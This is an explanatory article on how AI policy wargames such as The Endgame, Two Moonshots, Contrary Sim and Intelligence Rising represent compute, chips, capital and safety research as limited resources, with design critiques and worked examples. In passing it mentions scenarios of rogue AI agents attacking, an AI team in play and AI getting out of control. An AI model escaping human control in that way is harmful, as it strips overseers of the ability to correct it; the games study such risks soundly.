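# Compute, chips and capital as limited resources in AI strategy games

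## What these games simulate and which resources limit AI development

In AI strategy games, people play governments and companies in a scenario of how advanced artificial intelligence might develop. The games descend from the military wargame, which Prussian officers put into its modern form in the 1820s. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* describes a wargame as a representation of conflict or competition in which people make decisions and respond to the consequences, in a setting where it is safe to fail. Organisers use AI games to teach, to rehearse a crisis and to find problems nobody had thought of. The games cannot forecast, because one play can show that a course of events is plausible but, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017), not that it is probable.

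These games are usually tabletop exercises, facilitated games in which people play decision-makers and respond to an unfolding scenario. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) places the tabletop exercise between the decision game, an hour or two of questions about a prompt, and the full-scale wargame, which can last a week and take a year to plan.

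Many players hold jobs similar to their roles in the scenario. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France where groups of fifteen to twenty senior officials played Cabinet members during a wave of AI-enabled cyberattacks. In the exercise for RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants sat as a committee of the US National Security Council and advised the president on an attack by rogue AI agents. Other games add the heads of AI laboratories, the companies that build the most advanced models. The choice of roles strongly affects which resources players think about. A Cabinet that must respond to a cyberattack by the evening has no reason to buy chips, but they are a main concern for a laboratory head planning ten years ahead.

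### Turns and adjudication

In each turn of a wargame, players learn the situation, choose what to do, see the result and face a new situation. *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery*, from CSIAC, a US Defense Department information centre, treats this cycle as the basic tempo of any wargame. The amount of imagined time in a turn varies widely. The five turns of the Arctic crisis game in NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) covered about twenty-four hours in total, while each turn of *Intelligence Rising*, a game from CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, represents two years. Each player's chip supply is fixed over twenty-four hours, but in two years a player can order chips, install them and train several models, so the designer needs some rule for growth.

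The adjudicator is the person, panel or program that decides what the players' actions achieve. In rigid adjudication, fixed rules and tables determine the result. In free adjudication, the adjudicator uses their own judgement, and semi-rigid adjudication starts from the rules but lets the adjudicator depart from them. Free adjudication can handle situations the rules don't cover, including freeform actions, which players describe in their own words instead of choosing from a list. However, it takes a lot of work and, as CSIAC notes, leaves the result open to the adjudicator's opinions and biases.

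Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, measured part of that difference using 378 player actions from nine scripted games. Each action succeeded if a die roll reached a target. Epstein kept the rolls fixed and had AI judges set the targets twice. The second run changed 3 to 6 per cent of the outcomes when judges could only adjust a target from the rulebook, and 14 to 16 per cent when they set the target alone. These percentages measure consistency, not correctness, and can't be assumed to hold for human facilitators. But a resource count, like a rulebook target, gives facilitators a shared starting point. If the players' chips are written on a sheet, two facilitators who disagree about how much chips matter will still start from the same figure.

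### From money to usable compute

Compute is the computing power available for training, testing and running AI models. It comes from specialised chips, and capital is the first thing a laboratory needs to get access to them.

Laboratories seldom pay for large amounts of compute from cash in hand. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, describes one arrangement used by the AI developer Anthropic. A company created for the purpose borrows from investors, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the loan. The chip firm Broadcom, which profits from the sale, has promised to cover most of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stops paying. Doubt about whether the laboratory will earn enough to keep up its payments can hold up this kind of financing. Epoch AI concludes that finance is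 unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth, though its evidence comes from one borrower whose loans are backed by very large companies. The Information has presented capital as the primary bottleneck, in an account of a panel whose three speakers came from companies that rent out computing capacity and must raise the money to build it.

Developers with enough money still need to obtain chips. An advanced AI chip needs a processor die, stacks of fast memory and a packaging process that joins them, and a shortage of any one limits how many chips can be made. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 per cent of the world's supply of such memory and packaging in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced dies. Extra dies would therefore have done little to raise output that year. Governments can also restrict a country's access to chips through export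 controls, which limit the sale of chips or chipmaking equipment.

Chips can't be used until they are installed in a building with cooling, network links and a large power connection, and the site needs permits before any of these are built. Laboratories work with several developers at once because an empty site is a poor substitute for one that already has a grid connection. Once the roof is on, Epoch AI allows about 150 days by default for fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that chips start work between half a quarter and two quarters after they are sold.

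Usable compute grows only as fast as the weakest link in the chain, according to a Stanford course page. A supply shock, meaning a sudden loss or shortage of chips, power or money, can hit any link, and its effect depends on whether that link was the one limiting growth.

Once its compute is working, the laboratory can use it for a training run, the weeks or months of computation that produce a new model, or for deployment, which means running a finished model for users. Many experiments precede the final training run, and Denain and Wu (2026) point out in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that chips sit idle during these experiments because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs.

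### Stock and flow

Compute stock is the installed and powered AI chips that a player owns or rents at a given moment. Rented chips have to count because cloud companies own nearly all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Compute flow is the new chips that come into use in a given period.

An embargo cuts a laboratory's flow of new chips but leaves its existing stock alone, while a fire in a data centre or a government seizure cuts the stock at once and may leave the flow untouched. If a game represents compute as a single number, the adjudicator has to remember to distinguish these events. For example, suppose laboratory A has 100 chips and adds 10 each quarter, while laboratory B has 40 and adds 30. Both have 130 after three quarters, and B leads by 160 to 140 after four. If an embargo stops all deliveries on the first day, A stays at 100 and B at 40, so B never takes the lead.

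### Three uses for the same chips

Allocation is how a player divides a limited resource among uses in one turn. The main uses of a laboratory's compute are capability research, safety research and deployment.

Capability research is work meant to make AI systems more able, and the final training run accounts for only a small part of its compute. Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs made up 9.6 per cent of research compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, generating data and models that the companies never released. The error margins are wide and the sample is only three companies, but the share was small at all three even though OpenAI spent more than twenty times as much as either of the others. A designer who treats research compute as one large training run therefore leaves out most of its uses.

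Safety research aims to make AI systems behave as intended and to check whether they do. It also needs compute, because researchers have to run models to test them and train models to try out fixes. It is hard to find out how much compute it gets, partly because Epoch AI divides company spending into research compute, other compute, staff and the rest, with no separate category for safety. Safety research also overlaps with commercial work, since an experiment that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. A game designer has to separate the two more sharply than real accounts do, and where the designer draws the line affects how many resources safety seems to require.

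The compute needed for deployment grows in proportion to use. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* estimates that ten times heavier use costs the provider roughly ten times more, which is why subscriptions come with usage limits. Deployment also brings in revenue that can fund later compute. For 2025, Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic, drawn from press reports of the company's projections, show revenue of $4.5 billion and spending of $2.7 billion on compute for serving customers. That left $1.8 billion, before salaries, towards the $4.1 billion that the company spent on training. Investors had to supply the rest, and growing revenue is what persuades investors and lenders to do so.

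Whether that return justifies the lost research depends on when it arrives and how long the game lasts. Suppose one chip in deployment earns enough in a year to buy half a new chip, and a laboratory moves 20 of its 100 chips from research to deployment for one year, then moves them back. It loses 20 chip-years of research and gains 10 chips. If the new chips start work at once, the laboratory makes up the lost research by the end of the third year. If they take a year to arrive, it does so by the end of the fourth. The move therefore leaves the laboratory with less total research if the race ends in the second year, but much more if it lasts ten. Players may disagree about how much to deploy because they expect the game to last for different lengths of time.

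Real AI labs must also often commit to capacity before they know what customers will want. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), too much capacity reduces margins and too little sends customers to a rival. A game with a fixed income per deployed chip omits this risk.

### What the designer has to settle

Designers first have to decide whether to count a resource at all. Scarcity is a well-tried way of making players choose, and NATO Allied Command Transformation lists competition for scarce resources among the standard sources of friction in a wargame. But every count takes time to explain and update, and a game about how ministers communicate in a crisis may gain nothing from it. Compute is still limited in a game that doesn't count it, because the adjudicator has to judge from general knowledge whether a laboratory could have trained a given model by a given date.

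A designer who counts resources needs a unit, such as tokens, percentage shares or money. Tokens are abstract counters, perhaps five per player each turn, which players place on the projects they want to advance. A percentage share gives each player part of a total, such as all the world's AI chips, so one player's gain is always another's loss. A budget is a sum of money that players spend at listed prices. Shares can hide growth. If the world total doubles, a player who keeps a 20 per cent share has twice as many chips, but the number on the player's sheet stays the same.

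Tabletop games tend to pool several resources into one number because a person has to do the arithmetic, while a computer can track each resource separately. CSIAC's *Hybrid Adjudication* describes the same divide between the two kinds of game. Pooling makes a shortage of power or chips matter much less, because plenty of one resource can make up for a lack of another. For example, a laboratory with money for six units of compute, chips for six and power for two has fourteen points, while a rival with four of each has twelve. But each unit needs money, chips and power, so the first laboratory can run only two units and the rival can run four.

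Whether unspent amounts carry over depends on what the unit represents. Money and chips can be saved, although chips age, but computing time cannot, because an hour when a chip sits idle is lost. If players can save compute tokens and spend them all on one enormous training run, they have a strategy that no real laboratory has, unless the designer means the tokens to represent money or favours owed by a cloud company.

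Chips, data centres and factories also take time to arrive after they are paid for. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives estimates of almost no wait for rented chips, about half a year for purchased ones, one to two years for a new data centre and four to five for a new leading-edge chip factory. Some projects are much faster, and Elon Musk's company xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. With two-year turns, a designer can reasonably let most purchases arrive by the next turn and make only factories wait, but with three-month turns the same rule would deliver data centres several times too fast. *Delayed Effects*, a university page on game design from topical media & game development, adds the choice of whether players can see a delay coming. A visible delay rewards planning, while a hidden one feels like luck even if its length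 never varies.

Finally, the designer decides who sees each player's totals. The UK Ministry of Defence wants the reasons for each outcome to be open to scrutiny, but it also recommends hiding forces and intentions from opponents. A game can do both if everyone knows the rules but only the player who holds a resource knows how much they have. Showing everyone all the totals gives players better information than outsiders have in reality. For example, although OpenAI has published the power capacity of its data centres, Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 ranges from the equivalent of 1.25 million to 2.19 million Nvidia H100 chips. To reproduce this uncertainty, a designer could give each player an exact figure for their own stock and a range for everyone else's.

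## The Endgame and Two Moonshots, two exercises without a resource count

The Endgame and Two Moonshots are games about a race to build advanced AI, and neither counts the chips or money players can spend. Players of The Endgame announce what they do, and a game master decides what happens. In Two Moonshots, a mock committee of the US National Security Council advises the president, but the advice is never carried out in the game. The missing count causes much more trouble in The Endgame, because an impossible action there can become a fact that every other player has to deal with.

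### How The Endgame works

D. Scott Phoenix tested The Endgame with about forty players in Berkeley, California, shortly before presenting it to AI executives at a conference. A game designer who took part describes the session in *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, an essay that also sketches a successor game. (A megagame has dozens of players in many teams that bargain with each other.) The teams included OpenAI, the US and Chinese governments, the Public, the AI itself and Capital, which represented institutional investors. Most had three members. Over three rounds they made deals and declared actions, and the game master worked out the results.

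Players acted by saying what they wanted to do, such as releasing a new model as OpenAI or attacking American computer networks as China. Only their imagination, their characters' motives and the game master's discretion limited them. Phoenix trusted people to stay in character and not to give themselves impossible powers.

The critic, who is new to AI safety but not to games, objects that players couldn't know what the game master would allow. They couldn't tell whether a team could build chip factories in the Texas desert as its action for the round, whether it could also do something else, or what would happen if another team's plans got in the way. Without these answers, a player can't really plan and has to propose something and see how the game master reacts.

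Players in The Endgame also had nothing to allocate. A laboratory could announce a powerful new model and a huge safety programme in the same round, because neither took resources from the other. Players therefore never had to choose between spending compute on capability research and spending it on safety research, which is one of the hardest decisions a real laboratory faces.

Some of the problems in the Berkeley game had little to do with chips. The United States and China went to war early on. The three people playing the Public complained for two rounds and then launched a coup against the US government, but the game never resolved the coup. The critic blames a design that gave every team the same rules and types of action. That seems right, but neither a compute count nor any of the resources the critic goes on to propose would have settled the coup, because its outcome would depend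 on soldiers, officials and popular support.

### Five proposed resources

The critic wants firm limits on actions, set by five resources: fabrication, infrastructure, compute, talent and capital.

Fabrication is the capacity to make chips. Acquiring it takes talent, capital and time, and at the start of the game it exists only in certain places. The critic intends it to be the bottleneck for the whole game, and losing it to be a disaster. Infrastructure keeps both chip factories and compute running. It needs a modest amount of capital and little talent, and it is where governments and companies interact most. Compute is used to train and run models. Each laboratory has to build or rent its own, and uses a little every turn as upkeep and a lot whenever it trains a new model. Training models also takes talent, at least early in the game, but the same people could instead staff data centres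 or maintain older businesses such as Facebook. Capital buys the other resources and stakes in other teams.

Suppose a laboratory begins a round with ten units of capital, a chip factory costs eight and a training run costs five. The team in the Texas desert can then see that it can afford the factory or the training run, but not both. If the factory also takes four rounds to build, nobody in a three-round game will want it unless the designer rewards players for unfinished projects.

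These numbers are invented, because the essay gives no prices, building times or rates at which fabrication turns into compute. How the rules fill these gaps matters a great deal. Losing a factory, for example, should stop only the supply of new chips. If the rules require fabrication in order to use compute at all, losing one factory would shut down every laboratory at once.

The small upkeep charge also understates how much compute deployment uses. Deployment took about two-fifths of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025, by Epoch AI's figures. With so small a charge, a laboratory will have far too much compute left for research, and a sudden rush of customers will never force it to choose between serving them and developing its next model.

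Safety research has no clear place in the scheme either. In the critic's design, each new model earns its laboratory money, with diminishing returns, but may be dangerous. Teams can spend resources on fighting an AI that has got out of control, but the essay describes no way to spend them beforehand to make that less likely. A cautious laboratory could only train fewer models. The smallest fix would be to let a team spend some of its compute on testing a model before release, to lower the chance of disaster.

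Resources in this proposal limit what players can do but don't determine who wins. The critic rejects letting a team win by controlling a certain percentage of the world's data centres, since that victory would be absurd in a world where AI threatens everyone. Each team would instead have its own victory conditions, and all the human teams would lose if the AI met its conditions first.

### Investors and the chipmaker

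In Berkeley, three players ran Capital together. The critic would give each investor a separate fund, because investors want different things. One might sell shares in Google to invest in OpenAI. Another might have less cash but care about military AI, or about chip factories in the United States. Investors would buy stakes in companies, receive dividends, and gain some control over what the companies do.

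With several investors, a laboratory that is refused by one can try another in the same round, which it can't do when a single team holds all the capital. The next investor may ask for a larger stake or a say in which products come first. A laboratory that wants to delay a model for safety testing also has to explain the delay to an investor waiting for a dividend, which it would not have to do if it received a fixed income each turn. The drawback is that having several investors adds more negotiation to an already crowded game.

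The critic has doubts about giving the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC to a player. The company is vital, but its only goals would be to make chips, perhaps expand abroad, and avoid being blown up by China. The critic suggests that the organisers might run it themselves.

But this is hard to reconcile with the plan to make fabrication the bottleneck for the whole game. TSMC may be dull to play when chips are plentiful, but probably not in the game the critic describes, where somebody has to decide who gets scarce chips first. That may be the most powerful decision in the game. A player running the company could favour one laboratory, demand payment in advance, or trade supply for a promise of military protection. If the organisers run it instead, they need a rule for sharing out its chips, such as highest bidder first or equal shares, and that rule will strongly affect who wins the race.

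### What light rules gain

Phoenix had good reasons for leaving all this out. He described his approach, in the critic's paraphrase, as granular but not too granular. The game had to be very quick to teach because executives at a conference will not study a rulebook.

The short session also supports his position. By one participant's account, The Endgame took an hour and a half, which leaves half an hour for each of three rounds. Forty people in teams of three make about thirteen teams, so even if they did no bargaining, the game master would have little more than two minutes a round for each team. Tracking five resources for thirteen teams means keeping sixty-five numbers, all of which may change every round. Teams could keep their own accounts with counters or cubes, as board-game players do, but someone would still have to explain the system and catch the mistakes.

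The same participant had also played the AI Futures Project exercise, which tracks shares of the world's compute and took six hours or more, and thought the two games were perhaps about equally instructive. This is one person's impression, and nobody tested what players learned from either game. If the impression is roughly right, an organiser could run The Endgame once each for four different groups in the time the longer exercise takes.

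But this participant complained that in both games, they wanted to trust the simulation to respond accurately to creative strategies, and felt that this depended on how quickly the game master could make ad hoc rulings. So counting compute had not removed the problem. Resource rules can settle whether a laboratory has enough chips for a training run, but not what follows from a leaked memo or a secret treaty, and players in these games spend much of their time on such things.

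The best argument for resource limits may be that they free the game master from ruling on routine matters, which leaves more time for unusual ones. They also allow comparison between sessions. The critic hopes that organisers will change the starting conditions and watch what happens, but they can't test the effect of halving the chip supply unless the game tracks that supply. However, every price in a rulebook is a judgement the designer made in advance, perhaps a bad one, and players may take it for a fact. A game master who is wrong about chip factories can at least listen when an engineer at the table objects.

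A designer with ninety minutes can choose something between no numbers and sixty-five. Intelligence Rising, which pools researchers, data and compute, is one compromise. An even lighter one would give each laboratory a single figure for compute and leave everything else to discretion. That would answer the question about releasing new models, which comes up in nearly every round, using only about five numbers. The critic planned to develop the fuller version and hoped to test it near Toronto in mid-2026.

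### A language model as game master

If the game master's time is the main constraint, a language model might help, since it can read every team's plans at once. Contrary Sim, a game from Contrary Research, uses one. Five teams play the United States, China, two American laboratories and a coalition of European and other allied governments. In each of six rounds, every team privately submits one to three actions in ordinary language. The model processes all the actions together, describes what happens next and updates each team's four scores, which range from 0 to 100. Teams see only their own scores until the end, when the highest combined score wins.

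In the story, the leading laboratory starts with the most compute, China has to close the gap, the allied governments have little, and the safety-focused laboratory is running out of money. Yet the rules give no amounts. One sample action is to spend $15 billion on chip factories in the team's own country, but the rules describe no treasury to fund it. The only firm limit is the number of actions. The $15 billion programme uses one action, as does leaking a story to the *Washington Post*, and a $150 billion programme would also use one.

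The cap settles one question that troubled players in Berkeley, whether a team can build a factory and do something else too. It makes attention scarce and takes no time to teach, but money and chips are scarce only if the model consistently treats them that way.

A leading-edge chip factory takes far longer to build than the two years Contrary Sim covers, from mid-2026 to mid-2028, so it would produce chips only after the game ends. If a team starts one, a model that accounts for this might reward the team for reassuring investors but give it no new chips, while a model that overlooks it might raise the team's score as if the factory had opened. The player sees a paragraph of story and a change such as +12, and cannot easily tell whether the ruling considered the construction time. Epstein's results with AI judges suggest that even a rough price list would make rulings more consistent.

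Contrary Sim's calendar is also imprecise. Six rounds of about six months make three years, but the dates in the rules cover only two. No rule depends on this difference, though in a game that delivered chips every round, it would give each laboratory 50% more deliveries.

### Two Moonshots

In October 2025 RAND published findings from six runs of Two Moonshots. In the first turn, participants read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided on a $200 billion programme to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) within twelve months. AGI has no agreed definition, but many people use it to mean AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a human. In the second turn, a leading American company said it had passed a performance threshold that amounted to AGI, and asked the US government for direct support.

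The exercise belongs to a series with a common format, which RAND describes in its report on the rogue-agent scenario. Ten to sixteen people meet for two hours, without preparation. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, an expert briefs the group on the crisis, and the participants discuss courses of action that their imaginary staffs have drawn up. RAND writes both turns in advance, so a committee that wants to invest heavily in American laboratories in the first turn faces much the same company in the second as one that wants to do nothing.

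This is why the exercise doesn't need an adjudicator to rule on resources. The story continues whether or not a recommendation is feasible. RAND wants to find out what officials argue about in a crisis, what capabilities they wish they had and what plans somebody should write beforehand, so it helps to run the exercise often and with many kinds of people. Rich Girven, a member of the team behind the series, counted 52 sessions across nine scenarios at about the time the Two Moonshots report came out, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the total for the centre responsible in the hundreds. A RAND report published in November 2026 drew on 26 games about economic disruption alone. A game with a detailed resource system could hardly have reached so many people.

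### What the committees thought was holding the laboratories back

Participants in Two Moonshots debated which bottlenecks were slowing AI companies down. They often favoured investing capital and relaxing energy regulations. They also saw chances to give laboratories data they could not otherwise get, including proprietary, sensitive and classified material. Chips do not appear in RAND's list of key takeaways.

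The officials' list of money, energy rules and classified files may show which remedies they thought they had, more than what they believed was limiting the laboratories. Washington can provide or change all three, and people playing a president's advisers will naturally talk about what a president can do, so the list is not evidence that they thought chips were plentiful.

Participants' knowledge must also have varied. RAND sets its scenarios twelve to eighteen months ahead and tells participants to assume that the world is otherwise much as it is today. The real supply of chips and power therefore applies in the game, but participants have to know the facts already. The mix of participants can differ a lot between runs. In the rogue-agent exercise, one session had twelve analysts and two current or former officials, while another had eleven officials and no analysts. If groups playing Two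 Moonshots differed as much, a disagreement between them about bottlenecks might reflect only which participants knew about data centres.

Still, leaving the facts out has some merit. If RAND had handed out a sheet showing that chips were the limiting resource, the participants would have talked about chips, and RAND would not have learned what they believed beforehand.

The larger disagreements were about what AGI would mean. Some participants thought whoever reached it first would gain a lasting advantage, and wanted an aggressive response even if it meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or hold back Chinese work. Others gave safety more weight and were prepared to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China. Participants wanted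 the government to be able to check technical claims about AI itself and quickly assess whether a lead would last. They also wanted a framework for dealing with the companies.

### What could not be tested when nothing was spent

A group that recommends more money, looser energy rules and access to data does not show which it wants most. Suppose RAND had given each of the six groups ten points, and backing a laboratory's loans required six, emergency power permits four and secure access to government data three. The full list would require thirteen, so each group would have had to drop something, and RAND could have compared their choices. But the point values would be RAND's guesses, and a group might drop the loans because they required six points rather than because it thought money mattered least.

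The American company's request raises a similar problem. Direct support could mean cash, chips or electricity. When chips or electricity are scarce, giving them to the company leaves less for someone else, perhaps a rival laboratory, a government agency or the company's own customers. In Two Moonshots, a committee can promise support without saying who would get less.

The exercise also could not show how far $200 billion would get China in a year. Participants recognised that they had to judge whether the Chinese timetable was technically credible, which would depend heavily on compute. New data centres take so long to build that much of the money would probably still be tied up in construction after twelve months, unless China already had buildings with power and could fill them with chips it made itself or could buy under export controls. An intelligence estimate of China's compute stock,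 given as a range, would have let the committee use figures to argue about this. It would also have helped the participants who wanted an understanding with China, because they were offering to give up part of an American lead whose size nobody in the game could state.

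## Intelligence Rising, which pools researchers, data and compute

Intelligence Rising began much like The Endgame. For its first two years, players could take any action they liked, and the results depended on the facilitator's picture of the world. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) reports that most players wanted to play again, but that the sessions varied too much for the designers to see patterns. So the designers gave each team a limited amount of AI "talent" to divide among projects. They wanted players to compete for something scarce, partly because they expected the tension to produce more creative strategies.

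A five-day workshop in Oxford in 2019 produced the first complete structured version of Intelligence Rising. Four teams play the governments of the United States and China and two technology companies, originally Alphabet and Tencent, while a facilitator adjudicates. The teams race towards what the designers call radically transformative AI. In the game, this means either AGI, defined as a goal-driven agent, or a broad collection of AI services with no single agent in charge.

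### Five numbers and two actions

Each team has five numbers. One is research capacity, which measures how much AI research the team can do in a turn. The introductory slides for players, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, call it AI Talent and describe it as researchers, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues say it also covers data and compute. The other four are a budget, soft power (influence over opinion, laws and world events), hard power (military force) and cyber power (hacking and defence against it). Teams can use several points on one action. In one online game, China attacked Alphabet with three points of hard power and seven of cyber power in a single turn.

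Every turn, a team assigns its research capacity to projects and takes two policy actions, which it describes in its own words. These can be anything from a new law to a recruitment drive or a cyberattack. Teams choose without seeing each other's choices, and the facilitator then works out all the results at once. The limit of two actions makes attention scarce, as in Contrary Sim, but research has a separate supply, so a laboratory can lobby a minister without giving up a research project.

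According to the slides, teams must assign all their research capacity every turn. They can't save it up, which suits computing time, since unused time is lost. Teams can save budget, and may even win by doing so, because a team wins if its budget or one of its three powers stays three points above the next highest for a full turn. A company with a large budget therefore has a reason to keep its money instead of hiring researchers.

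### One turn from the published slides

The slides show three cards from the first level of language research. General Language Model is a research paper that yields +1 talent, Prompt Continuation is a product that yields +1 budget, and Automated Propaganda is a capability that yields +1 soft power. Teams have to develop a technology before they can turn it into products and capabilities.

Dice decide whether a project succeeds. Under the 2020 rules a team rolls one die for each point of research capacity on the project, and the slides count a 5 or 6 as a success. If a single success is enough to finish a project, which the slides leave open, the chances are:

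| Research capacity on one project | Chance of finishing it this turn |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 56% |
| 3 | 70% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 5 | 87% |
| 6 | 91% |

Suppose Alphabet starts with four points of research capacity and three of budget (these starting figures are invented). In the first turn it puts all four points on the General Language Model paper and has an 80 per cent chance of finishing it. If it succeeds, the paper attracts researchers and Alphabet's capacity rises to five. Alphabet also uses a policy action and one point of budget to hire people, which raises its capacity to six if that works too. In the second turn it puts three points on Prompt Continuation and three on another paper, with a 70 per cent chance of finishing each. If both succeed and the other paper also brings +1 talent, Alphabet ends the turn with a capacity of seven and its budget back at three.

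Research therefore builds capacity for more research. Papers raise that capacity directly, and products raise the budget, which teams can spend on hiring more people. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that company teams prioritized projects that would increase their research capacity, and often used their policy actions to recruit researchers or poach them from competitors.

The loop has limits, because each extra point on the same project adds less. A second point raises the chance of success by 22 percentage points, but a sixth raises it by only 4. A large laboratory therefore does better to run several projects at once. Six points spent on one project complete 0.91 projects on average, while the same six split evenly among three complete 1.67. Rivals can also build on any paper the leader makes public.

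The cards in Intelligence Rising don't include the cost of serving customers. Once a team has developed Prompt Continuation, it collects its budget point and can move all its research capacity to something else, so deployment competes with research only while the team is building the product.

### Researchers and chips in the same number

In 2019 the designers were thinking of talent, because they had watched researchers gather at DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, where each breakthrough attracted more talented people. They now see compute as the dominant factor in who leads. The game uses one number for both, although laboratories gain and lose them in different ways. Gaining +1 talent from a paper makes sense if talent means researchers, who like to work with successful colleagues, but publishing a paper doesn't give a laboratory more chips. A rival can also hire away a laboratory's researchers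 with a better offer, but not its processors.

The study gives four examples of attempts to raise research capacity, which the game represents with a single number: Alphabet opens research centres in Europe and Africa, the US government gives more visas to AI researchers, Tencent recruits through its video games, and China invests in making chips. If the facilitator awards one point for each, a visa programme adds as much capacity as a chip factory, and just as soon, even though the factory takes years to build. A laboratory with plenty of researchers but too few chips would also benefit from the visas, although in reality the new researchers would have to wait for computing time.

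Still, a dozen people can learn how the pooled number works in a few minutes, and the facilitator has only one figure per team to update. Pooling has also aged better than a more precise rule might have. In 2019 the designers could easily have written detailed rules for researchers and almost none for chips, and they would have had to rebuild the game when compute became the main concern.

### Paying for safety

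Safety projects are in the same technology tree as other projects, and teams use the same research capacity for both. A laboratory that works on safety must therefore give up some other research, which it never had to do in The Endgame.

How much a laboratory gives up by working on safety depends on its size. In the table, a laboratory with six points that moves two of them to a safety project lowers its chance of finishing a capability project from 91 to 80 per cent. A laboratory with three points that does the same lowers its chance from 70 to 33 per cent. Both have a 56 per cent chance of finishing the safety project. The dice therefore make safety work a greater sacrifice for a company trying to catch up than for the leader, which may well be true of real companies too.

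Teams can do any of this research in secret, and the facilitator then resolves it privately. At least one of a team's two policy actions must be public, but the slides include no such rule for research. Secrecy hides results from rivals and makes promises easy to break. In one of the study's examples, Microsoft signs a treaty not to advance AI until all the safety research is complete, but continues in secret.

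In a few games, teams agreed to slow or share development. Facilitators could then ask each team privately whether it was complying, and usually at least one was not. Cheating was harder if the teams had put more effort into verification. But inspectors can't compare a team's chips with the training runs it has declared, because the game pools compute with researchers and data in a single number.

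Teams can steal from a laboratory even if it works in secret. The facilitators name the theft of trained models and research secrets as one of the most common events in their games. Late in the game, one alliance surprisingly often led in AI research while the other led in cyber power. A team short of research capacity can then steal what it could not have developed, so a lead in research resources is worth much less if the leading team has neglected its defences.

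The benefit of safety research comes at the end of the game, when a team that has developed transformative AI rolls to find out whether it is safe. Everyone loses if the team's safety measures were insufficient, though facilitators differed somewhat in how they judged this. When several teams deploy in the final turn, each rolls separately, and everyone loses if even one system is unsafe. If each team has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, the chance that all of them are safe is 80 per cent with one team, 64 per cent with two and 51 per cent with three. A careful team therefore has good reason to give its safety research away. It also has good reason to let someone else fund the research, and company teams often tried to persuade governments to do so.

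Avin had earlier managed a project that also set AI research against safety research, a modification of the computer strategy game Civilization V that Shai Shapira developed for CSER. Rock Paper Shotgun's *How the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's Civ V mod* describes how it works. Players win by accumulating AI research points from special buildings, but every research centre on the map, whoever owns it, raises a shared risk counter, and everybody loses if the counter reaches 800. Safety centres slow it down, but players can start AI research long before they can build them, so they are tempted to build too many research centres early. The reviewer had such a large lead that it was easy to wait for the safety centres, and thought a closer contest would have made the choice interesting. The reviewer also objected that players can see exactly how near disaster is, when nobody knows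 this about real AI. Intelligence Rising avoids that problem by leaving safety to a roll at the end.

### What a two-year turn hides

Each turn of the game represents two years, with a US election every second turn. A training run starts and finishes within a single turn, so players never have to decide whether to begin now or wait for better chips, or whether to release a model before a rival does. A company that launches a product in the first month of a turn earns the same budget point as one that launches in the last month, although in reality the earlier launch would bring in almost two more years of income.

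Long turns also produce ties. The facilitators found that more than one team often developed transformative AI in the final turn, a pattern they call "winners take all". Some of those ties may exist only because the turns are so long. A laboratory that finished eighteen months before its rival would have a long time to use its lead, but if both finish in the same turn, they roll for safety together. Shorter turns make it possible to distinguish a long lead from a near tie.

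### The study of 43 games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. Their evidence is mainly the recollections of three facilitators, Shahar Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher. Facilitators were supposed to fill in a form after each game, but the team had forms for only 17 of the 43. The fourth author, Alexander Saeri, who had not facilitated, refreshed each facilitator's memory with a document based on that facilitator's own forms. Each facilitator then independently listed his answers to three broad questions, and the three sorted the answers into clusters.

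They also helped to design the game and wrote the paper, as they acknowledge, and they had been trading lessons with one another throughout these years, so their three recollections are not independent. The study mostly gives frequencies in phrases such as "in most games", without a count. The players were also unusual. At least 39 of the games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, and the five conference games all took place at meetings of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common.

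Some of the findings were more or less built into the rules. The designers set up the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, and the facilitators then noticed that companies outpaced governments in most games. The observation may still hold outside the game, but the choices players made when the rules left them free to choose are better evidence about the real world.

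By that standard, the players' hoarding is weak evidence that real laboratories hoard. Players tried hard to accumulate resources, especially research capacity, but this was good play because research capacity produces more research capacity, and a three-point lead in budget or power can win the game. The facilitators also point to real companies racing to buy as many chips as they can, which is better evidence of hoarding by laboratories than anything the players did.

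Companies racing to finish first tended to put most of their capacity into capability research. As transformative AI came close, they hurriedly assigned capacity to the missing safety technologies and encouraged others to do the same. Leaving safety until late is reasonable under the game's rules. Alphabet, in the earlier example, grew from four points to seven in two turns. If it puts all seven on a safety project in the third turn, it has a 94 per cent chance of finishing it. Putting two points on the project in each of the three turns would have given it a 91 per cent chance and left less for growth.

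But this comparison assumes that Alphabet stayed lucky, that it had only one safety project to finish and that no rival ended the race in the second turn. It also assumes that Alphabet could move everyone to safety research immediately. The rules allow this, but real laboratories would find it much harder. The facilitators warn that there may not be time to adapt existing safety research to a system it was not meant for. A rule that let teams move only two or three points a turn between capability and safety would make players start safety research earlier.

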